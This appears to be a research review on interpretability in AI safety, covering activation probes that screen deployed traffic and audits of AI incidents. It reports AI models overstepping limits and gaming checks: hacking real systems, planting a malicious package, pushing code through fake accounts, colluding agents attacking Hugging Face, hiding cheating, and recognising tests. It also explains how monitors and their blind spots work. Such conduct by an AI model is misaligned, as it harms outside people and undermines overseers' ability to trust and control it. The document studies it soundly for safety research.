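NLAs don't fit neatly into either research tradition. Unlike the output of top-down methods, an NLA's output can include things that nobody thought to ask about. SAEs share this advantage, and both learn by reconstructing activations. But an NLA does not break the model into parts, as circuit analysis does, or show what algorithm the model is running. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as a black box.

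An NLA's method is closer to the top-down tradition, because it treats an activation as a whole and can also produce steering vectors. But several of its developers worked on SAEs and attribution graphs, so the bottom-up tradition could also claim credit if credit depends on who did the work. Bottom-up work also contributed directly to the auditing result by identifying the layer at which the NLA could detect the hidden objective.

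## Monitoring of deployed systems

A monitor has to judge every exchange on a busy service, often while the model is still writing its answer, whereas an auditor can spend hours on one model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all arrived at much the same design, in which a probe reads the activations of all the traffic and passes the small share that looks suspicious to a slower, more accurate check.

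### Why the first stage has to be cheap

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The probe catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or 19,998. A more expensive model then reviews the roughly 20,100 flagged exchanges instead of all 1,000,000.

Only about one in 210 of the probe's flags is correct, so the company could not block every flagged exchange. It can tolerate that many false alarms because a flag only sends the exchange to a second model for review. The five harmful exchanges that the probe missed are a bigger problem because they never reach the second model. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many unnecessary reviews.

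The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $q$ is the share of traffic passed on. Let $c_2 = 1$ and $q = 0.02$. If the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing, the total is 0.02, a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to the second model. If it is a small language model at a third of the second model's price, the total is 0.35, and nearly all of that goes on the first stage.

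Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem with their first system, which had two stages and no probes. A small language model screened everything and passed about 10 per cent to a model that cost roughly three times as much to run. The small model accounted for about 77 per cent of the total cost, as the formula predicts.

### Anthropic's screen for weapons requests

The version with a probe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe combines activations from all of Claude's layers and updates its score as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's opinion still counts at that point, because the final score is a weighted sum:

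$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. A conversation may be innocent for several paragraphs before it turns dangerous, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the innocent part harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens at a time, to smooth out isolated spikes, and then weight the loss at each position $t$ by

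$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of $-2$, $0$ and $2$, their weights are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The probe thus learns mostly from the places where it is most confident of harm, and pays little for having judged the opening harmless. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, the same rule heavily punishes a confident false alarm.

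The researchers compared four systems. Compute is relative to the earliest system, and an attack is high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute | High-risk attacks found by testers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
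| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in cost. Removing the small language model cuts the cost from 27.8 to about 6.4, and passing on 5.5 per cent of traffic instead of 10 per cent cuts it further to 3.5.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no single attack that worked on all eight questions. But at the earliest system's rate, they would have expected only 3.7 high-risk attacks in that many attempts, and about 12 per cent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Experts outside the main testing programme had also broken the two-stage system that lacked probes more thoroughly than its regular testers did.

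The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on its verdicts. This rate is an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, since some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous exchanges the system missed. It is also slightly higher than the rate for the cascade without a probe. In separate tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

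One finding suggests that the probe does more than reduce costs. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempted attacks, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the other language model's did, so the two tended to make different mistakes. Activations may hold information that a classifier reading the text misses. But the probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku, and a text classifier built on Sonnet, like the one Anthropic used to label the probe's training data, might have noticed the same things.

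### Google DeepMind's screen for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they can closely resemble requests to defend a system, and both look a lot like ordinary programming. The probes monitor only the user's input, and they read a single layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The plain linear probe, which averages its scores over the whole input, failed badly on long inputs. This matters because Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. The design the team selected takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token document score 5 each, the rest score $-1$, and all have equal weight. The average over the whole document is $-0.94$, which looks harmless, but the highest ten-token average is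 5.

Training on long documents also works, but it took 22 times as much compute. Researchers trained the selected probe only on short ones. The table compares its error rates on test data with those of the linear probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
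| Coding requests with very long inputs | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long inputs | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated adversarial tests | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

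Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer documents. Some of the team's other designs caught every attack in long inputs but flagged over 40 per cent of harmless ones, which would make them useless in practice.

The researchers chose a threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Even so, a 0.7 per cent rate means 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary coding requests. The full design for Gemini therefore has two thresholds. The probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. When that model was Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The probe by itself costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Kramár and colleagues write that one version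 of their probe outperforms all the language models they tried, but in their detailed results Flash does slightly better, with an overall error of 2.04 per cent against the probe's 2.50.

These figures come from laboratory tests, whose data differ from live traffic. The findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed, but those probes may have different designs or thresholds. The tested probes miss enough in adversarial tests that the team considers robustness to determined attackers a long way off. The results are better evidence that such probes can screen traffic with little compute than that they can reliably stop attackers.

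### OpenAI's monitors for users and for its own agents

OpenAI uses probes on both user messages and model responses. Its GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra, from mid-2026, run with activation classifiers that focus on sensitive subjects and, according to OpenAI's system card, can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifier pauses the response and hands it to a separate reasoning model, which either lets it continue or withholds it. Another fast classifier scans the text of every conversation for information related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so the probes supplement a text-based screen.

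The other use is monitoring OpenAI's models inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that monitors agents for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour. Activation probes form "Layer 0". The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and human responders. OpenAI aims to step in before an incident grows. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. *Rogue AI agents*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, adds that OpenAI's activation classifiers run on every token a model generates.

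*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research review, points out that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes target misuse, not misalignment. When a person asks for help with a weapon, the danger is usually visible in the request or the answer, and an expert can label enough examples to train and test a probe. But an agent working against its developers may produce text and actions that look normal. Researchers then have few confirmed cases to learn from, and they can't easily count the ones a monitor missed. They can test the monitor on staged incidents, but those raise the same doubts about realism as planted flaws do in an auditing game.

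The results so far give reasons for caution. *Rogue AI agents* cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. At first, probes for deception did well as the tasks got harder, while a prompted black-box monitor got worse. In later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and model organisms, the probes got worse too. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are more encouraging. Its researchers have shown that the probes detect reward hacking in open models, and suggest using them to pause a training run when a model starts to cheat or to find broken tasks that encourage cheating. They have not yet shown that intervening in these ways helps.

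Optimising a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable. A developer who wants to use a probe both to watch a model and to improve it therefore has to be careful that the second use does not undermine the first.

### Sparse autoencoders in production

The bottom-up tradition has one documented success in monitoring deployed systems. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal data in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by a business to safeguard a language model.

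The filter runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model that operates alongside the model that answers the user. It does not use the activations of the answering model. A sparse autoencoder converts activations from a middle layer of Llama into features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Goodfire could not train on customers' real data, so it trained on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested the filter on real ones.

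SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes in most of the benchmark comparisons, but here they generalized better from synthetic to real messages. Goodfire was surprised by this and offers several possible reasons. The shift may have been larger than in earlier studies, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, the task required a label for each token, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. With English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. In *Rogue AI agents*, simpler probes were again more accurate than SAE probes, this time at predicting whether a model was about to take a risky action. The Rakuten result therefore shows that SAE probes can do better under some conditions, but nobody has yet established which conditions matter.

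The comparison with black-box methods depends on the choice of baseline:

- Prompting Llama itself to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51 per cent, while the SAE probe scored 96. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real items that the method finds.
- Larger prompted models performed about as well as the probe but cost more, about 10 times as much for GPT-5 Mini and 500 times for Claude Opus 4.1.
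- A fine-tuned text classifier, considerably smaller than Llama, found as many items as the SAE probe when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when a partial match was enough.

The last of these is the most damaging, because the classifier needs no SAE and no large model. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argues that a company with many rules can keep adding probes to the same Llama model at almost no extra cost, whereas each new rule would mean retraining a fine-tuned classifier or adding another. That is plausible for a firm with dozens of rules, but the published test covers only one task, and Goodfire is reporting on its own product.

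The Rakuten filter is a modest safety result. Leaks of personal data do real harm, but a filter that reads Llama's activations gives information only about the message and cannot reveal what the agent answering the customer was planning. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes read the activations of the model they protect, so they also need less compute.

None of these systems uses circuits. An attribution graph explains one response to one prompt and needs a person to interpret it, so it could not currently screen live traffic. None of the systems relies on steering vectors either. The top-down tradition does much better on this test, but nearly all of its success comes from probes.

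### What adoption shows

Running a monitor takes compute and engineering time, and it annoys users. A company's decision to keep running one is in some ways better evidence than a benchmark score, because the company has to weigh these drawbacks and a benchmark leaves them out. But the decision only shows that the method is worthwhile to that company. Companies also adopt safeguards to save money, reassure customers or satisfy regulators, and a safeguard can do all of this without reducing harm.

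Anthropic's probe replaced most of the work of a more expensive safeguard that was already effective, so a large part of its value is the money it saves. The lower cost may still improve safety indirectly, because an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic, which limited where the company could use them. If the cheaper system protects models that would otherwise have gone unprotected, it reduces risk even without catching a larger share of attacks. Showing this would require a record of which services gained protection because the cost fell.

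Counts of blocked requests are also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The figure covers all the safeguards together, and stricter rules would raise it even if the number of attackers stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards interfere with harmless work, and lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

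A developer could produce better evidence by having experts review a random sample of the exchanges the probe passed, as well as those it flagged, and counting the dangerous ones that no other safeguard caught. Even this would not measure harm from weapons that could kill thousands of people, because successful attacks are so rare, with or without the monitor, that no realistic count could show a decline.

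Low adoption of these probes is weak evidence against them, because most companies that deploy AI could not use them on a closed model even if they were sure the probes worked. *Rogue AI agents* notes that a business using a closed model can read its outputs and logs but generally not its activations, so it has to trust the provider to do this kind of monitoring.

### Is a probe interpretability at all?

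Some researchers accept that probes are useful but deny that interpretability deserves the credit. They argue that a probe is ordinary machine learning, and that an engineer could build the same classifier without understanding the model, by treating its activations as a list of unexplained numbers.

The way developers built these systems mostly supports the objection. Anthropic's probe did best when it used every layer, so nobody had to know where Claude represents dangerous chemistry. The probe learned what counts as dangerous from another classifier's labels. Google DeepMind went further and gave part of the design work to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve started from an existing probe and, guided only by error rates, found a design about as good as the team's best. The researchers also found the failure on long inputs through testing,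 and they fixed it by changing how the probe combines scores.

Defenders of the opposite view reply that a probe works only because models represent some concepts as directions in their activations. If a model represented cyberattacks in a more tangled way, a weighted sum of its activations could not detect them, and a monitor would need a much larger network. Interpretability researchers have spent years finding out which concepts correspond to directions, in which layers they appear, and when an apparent match is only a coincidence. An engineer who tries a small probe is relying on that work, even if they haven't read it.

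This reply shows that probes depend on a fact about models, but an engineer can use that fact without knowing it. People used logistic regression on activations before anyone could explain well why it worked, and much of the evidence for the explanation came from successful probes. With plenty of labelled data, an engineer can find a working probe by trial and error. Access to activations has therefore contributed more to misuse screening than any explanation of them has.

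The reply is stronger where labels are scarce. Goodfire derived its direction for reward hacking from simple synthetic examples. To check whether the direction represented cheating in general or some quirk of those examples, the researchers looked at which passages of ordinary text activated it most strongly. This was an attempt to understand what the model represents, and it gave them a reason to trust the probe beyond its training data. Labels will often be scarce when monitoring for misalignment, because developers have few confirmed examples of the behaviour they most want to catch.

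## Audits before release and investigations after incidents

A real model has no planted flaw to check an audit against, so the evidence on whether interpretability helps in practice comes from case reports in system cards and in the assessments developers publish after incidents. A case report counts for more if the finding was new, if someone outside the company confirmed it, and if the company then changed its training, release plans or safeguards.

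### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The model behaved considerably better than earlier Claude models on ordinary tests, but it was also far better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a later news article, explains that researchers therefore could not easily tell whether the model was aligned or only behaved well when it guessed that an evaluator was watching.

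Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ in the tests it recognises and at a rate $m_0$ in the others. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

In a hypothetical example, a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests as tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves in 10 per cent of the rest, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. If its successor recognises 99 per cent but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the new model looks ten times safer. Both models would still misbehave 10 per cent of the time in situations that have the same incentives to misbehave but don't look like tests.

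More realistic tests would lower $a$, and Anthropic did filter its automated audits for realism. But a model that is good at spotting artificial details will still spot some, so the company's researchers also lowered $a$ by suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and running the tests again.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare the model's internal representations at different stages of training, and found that features connected with recognising artificial situations had grown stronger. Suppression needs only a direction to subtract, which a simple steering vector provides. The discovery can be credited to the bottom-up tradition and the suppression method to the top-down tradition.

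Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which opened its December 2025 post with this case, says that misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. This pair of numbers simplifies the result, because the system card reports effects separately for honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and for longer, multi-turn audits. Users rarely set such traps, so 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. If random vectors of the same size do not produce a similar increase, the original rate was zero partly because the model recognised the test.

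The experiment provided a new kind of evidence, because a transcript can show that a model suspects a test but not what it would have done without that suspicion. Outsiders could not easily repeat the experiment because it requires access to the model's activations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also examined the model before release, and their results are in a separate section of the card.

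The effect on the release is harder to see. Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and, according to the card, chose them based on tests of dangerous capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. The suppression experiment instead checked the reassuring alignment results. A much worse outcome might have delayed the release, but we can't tell because the release went ahead.

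### Unspoken suspicions in the 2026 models

Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The NLAs indicated this evaluation awareness on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, but in under 1 per cent of real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, privately considered the possibility that it was being tested.

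NLAs produce some false descriptions, so the difference between 26 per cent and 1 per cent is more reliable than either figure. If false alarms were equally common in both settings, they could explain at most one of the 26 percentage points. But the rates may differ because benchmark problems have a recognisable format, which the describing model might associate with tests even if Claude doesn't. The figures also don't show that the suspicion changed Claude's behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

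*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, also describes a case of concealment. An early version of the model accidentally saw the forbidden answers to its task through an overly broad database query. It submitted the leaked value but widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Features for rationalising theft and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so, and a text description of the activations mentioned cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability". The summary quotes the model's aim for the interval as "tight but not implausibly tight", which already points to concealment, so the internal evidence mostly strengthened a suspicion that the visible behaviour would have raised without it. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version, but the summary does not connect the improvement with anything researchers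 found in the activations.

A less flattering result comes from a review that Anthropic introduced for Mythos Preview. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to examine the model before the company let its own staff use it widely as an agent. *Section 4a*, another summary of the card, says that they ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. They missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic found later by monitoring the model's use inside the company. The miss counts against every method in the review, not just the white-box ones, and 24 hours is very little time to study tasks that run for a day or more. Still, this is one of the few recorded cases in which interpretability researchers examined a real model in advance and later events showed what they had missed.

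In the system card for its successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. A list of actions could not supply this finding about motive. Yet Anthropic's overall judgment in the card was that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic later described Mythos 5 as unusually misaligned compared with its more recent models.

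### The break-ins by Claude models

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

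Interpretability had no part in finding these incidents. The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth case, which staff found while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity. Describing activations at that scale would be extremely expensive.

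Researchers used interpretability to try to explain what had happened. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, to solve its exercise. It spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address and a phone number to register with. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated.

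In July Anthropic took that reasoning more or less at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic's September assessment attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence to suit what it was already doing, and to recklessness. It used several methods, with these results for Mythos 5:

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
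|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Checked how Mythos 5 had interpreted what it saw | Treated 1% of the evidence as clear signs of the real internet |
| Fresh copies of the model | Showed them the same evidence one piece at a time | Judged 79% to be from real systems |
| Follow-up questions | Told the model that operators would not read its answer | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
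| Edited replays | Added signs of the real internet just before the plan to upload the package | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the rate of harmful action stayed near 45% |
| Template lens | Looked for words of doubt in activations while the text called the internet simulated | Found at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLAs | Described activations at 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation | Found signs that the internet was real at 44 (19%) |

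The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The template lens and the NLAs are the only white-box methods in the table.

The first four rows undermine the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. Instead, it wrote that the internet might be real and carried on. Only a blunt statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

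The white-box methods addressed the narrower question of whether the model had doubts that it kept out of its reasoning. Both found slight signs that it did. Anthropic rightly calls these results "inconclusive on their own". The template lens's control rate was about 70 per cent of its rate in the passages of interest, so most of those signs would probably have appeared anyway. The NLA figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA uses the word "real" about a simulated exercise. The word is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page worked rather than that it was outside the exercise.

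Asking the model had produced stronger evidence of doubt. When researchers paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan and questioned it, the model acknowledged in up to about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and to almost zero later. The NLA finding was a new description of the model's internal state, but it supported a conclusion that questioning had already suggested.

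NLAs also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4 per cent) in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. Some NLA descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was in fact writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the NLA may only have described the text.

#### Two other models

The second incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It lost contact with its target, concluded after some tests that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, and attacked neighbouring machines. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it stood down in only 5.5 per cent of cases, although the original transcript alone would suggest that it reliably does so when it realises its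 mistake.

Using NLAs, the researchers found one consistent sign of rationalisation in the original transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Their white-box analyses of its reasoning otherwise showed no evidence of hidden beliefs. They also asked the model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not and then carried on, and NLAs showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these. They showed no reliable sign in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and chose to stop.

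This design is better than a bare count because it includes a comparison. But with a rate of only 10 in 210, a small comparison group proves little. The model said it would not proceed in only 15 other answers to the same question. If those were the whole comparison group, there would be about a 50% chance that none showed signs of rationalisation, even if the true rate were the same.

The third incident needed no such analysis because the model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote openly that it had found a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. In replays, a banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model acted against the company from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator reduced the share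 to zero. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The replays showed that the model's mistake was about permission, and they showed how to prevent it.

#### What changed afterwards

Anthropic made several changes that it connects with the incidents. It added pre-release tests, including an exercise with no permitted solution, introduced live monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and expanded the training that teaches models to accept failure. It justifies these changes with evidence from behaviour, transcripts and training experiments. The white-box evidence supports the diagnosis of biased reasoning, but nothing in the assessment suggests that the company would have acted differently without that evidence.

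A better audit could have affected Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first version's training included early environments meant to teach the model appropriate limits. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

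Here the developer was choosing between two candidate models, so a tool that revealed the difference between them in time could have changed which one people received. In its account of the choice, Anthropic mentions behavioural tests and employees' opinions but no comparison of the models' internals. The later experiment was also behavioural, so better behavioural tests might have been enough to reveal the difference.

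The assessment's monitoring results offer a more practical argument for white-box methods. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead in this way. The company's cyber classifiers, which used probes to score the models' actions, flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three transcripts. But those classifiers are meant to flag hacking exercises, so developers switch them off for such tests. Left on, they would have stopped the permitted work as well as the attack.

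### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident of its own that July. Mythos 5 was again attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, this time with internet access it had been given deliberately. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned about the code, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and tried to put the code back. Nobody approved the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

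The institute published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), alongside Anthropic's. The investigation relied mainly on edited replays, written reasoning and direct questions. In long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its earlier work to save space. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it about the situation.

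After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

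The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers often use such files. Every invalid argument they found favoured continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model they tested. The institute therefore reached much the same diagnosis as Anthropic by studying a separate incident. This independently confirms the biased reasoning, but not the NLA and template-lens results, which concern what the model did not put into words.

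Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the reasoning and answers they rely on both come from the model under investigation, and that it isn't clear how to verify them. They add that they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning. If future models write down less of their reasoning, such investigations will get harder. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are already weakening.

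#### An open question about newer models

The researchers next built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The newer Claude models did so far less often, with Opus 5 at 1 per cent, Mythos 5.1 at 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 at zero.

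XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models mentioned it much more often.

The same problem arose with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, when the stakes were lower, and the same experiment would address it. Researchers could suppress evaluation awareness in Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1, run the 100 exercises again and compare the results with those for random vectors. If the attack rate stayed near zero, better training would be the more likely explanation. A large rise would suggest that the improvement came partly from the model recognising that it was being tested. Reading more transcripts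 would separate these explanations much less well, because both predict good behaviour when the model recognises a test.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Its attacks may therefore exaggerate what it would do on the real internet. Suppressing its awareness of the simulation would be one way to test this. The institute would need activations or the developer's cooperation for either experiment. It can't count on cooperation, since eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's testing before release.

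### Investigations that worked from the outside

Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance is the clearest case of researchers explaining alarming behaviour without examining the model's internals. They read Gemini's reasoning, suspected confusion over which instruction had priority, and ended the resistance by rewording the prompt.

The explanation was new, but Palisade's results with OpenAI's models gave it only mixed external support. A developer can act on it by stating priorities more clearly, but there is no public record that it changed Gemini's training or safeguards. Most of the white-box cases have the same gap. The study shows that methods that take little effort can be enough when a model's reasoning is a reliable guide to its behavior. Mythos 5's reasoning was not, and the researchers needed replays to find that out.

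Published investigations of the largest incident of 2026 also seem to have relied mainly on transcripts. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Transcripts can support the main findings because messages between agents leave a written record. The conclusion about motive is less secure, for the same reasons as in the Mythos 5 case.

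Anthropic investigated one possible cause by building a simplified simulation of the attack, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight production Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This comparison of how differently trained models behave is evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead to such attacks. The exploits in the simulation were deliberately easy, so it measured willingness rather than skill, and it doesn't establish what caused the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. It still points to training environments that reward cheating as something a developer can change.

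### No team worked without the tools

None of these cases had a control group. The people who applied NLAs to Mythos 5's transcript already had its reasoning, its answers and the replays, and they knew that the main suspicion was dishonest reasoning. The result doesn't show what they would have concluded without NLAs, or whether someone with only the NLA descriptions would have reached the same diagnosis. A company could find out fairly easily by giving the same incident to two teams, providing only one with white-box tools, and comparing their reports before either team learned the other's conclusions.

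Publication also introduces bias, because a vivid description of a model rationalising its way towards an attack is likely to appear in a report, while confusing output probably won't. The UK researchers state that they picked their excerpts for clarity from small random samples, and anyone who illustrates a long transcript with a few lines faces the same pressure to choose clear ones. Anthropic published some disappointing results, including the general lack of hidden beliefs in the research model's reasoning. But without a list of every audit in which a company tried a method, nobody can calculate how often the method helped.

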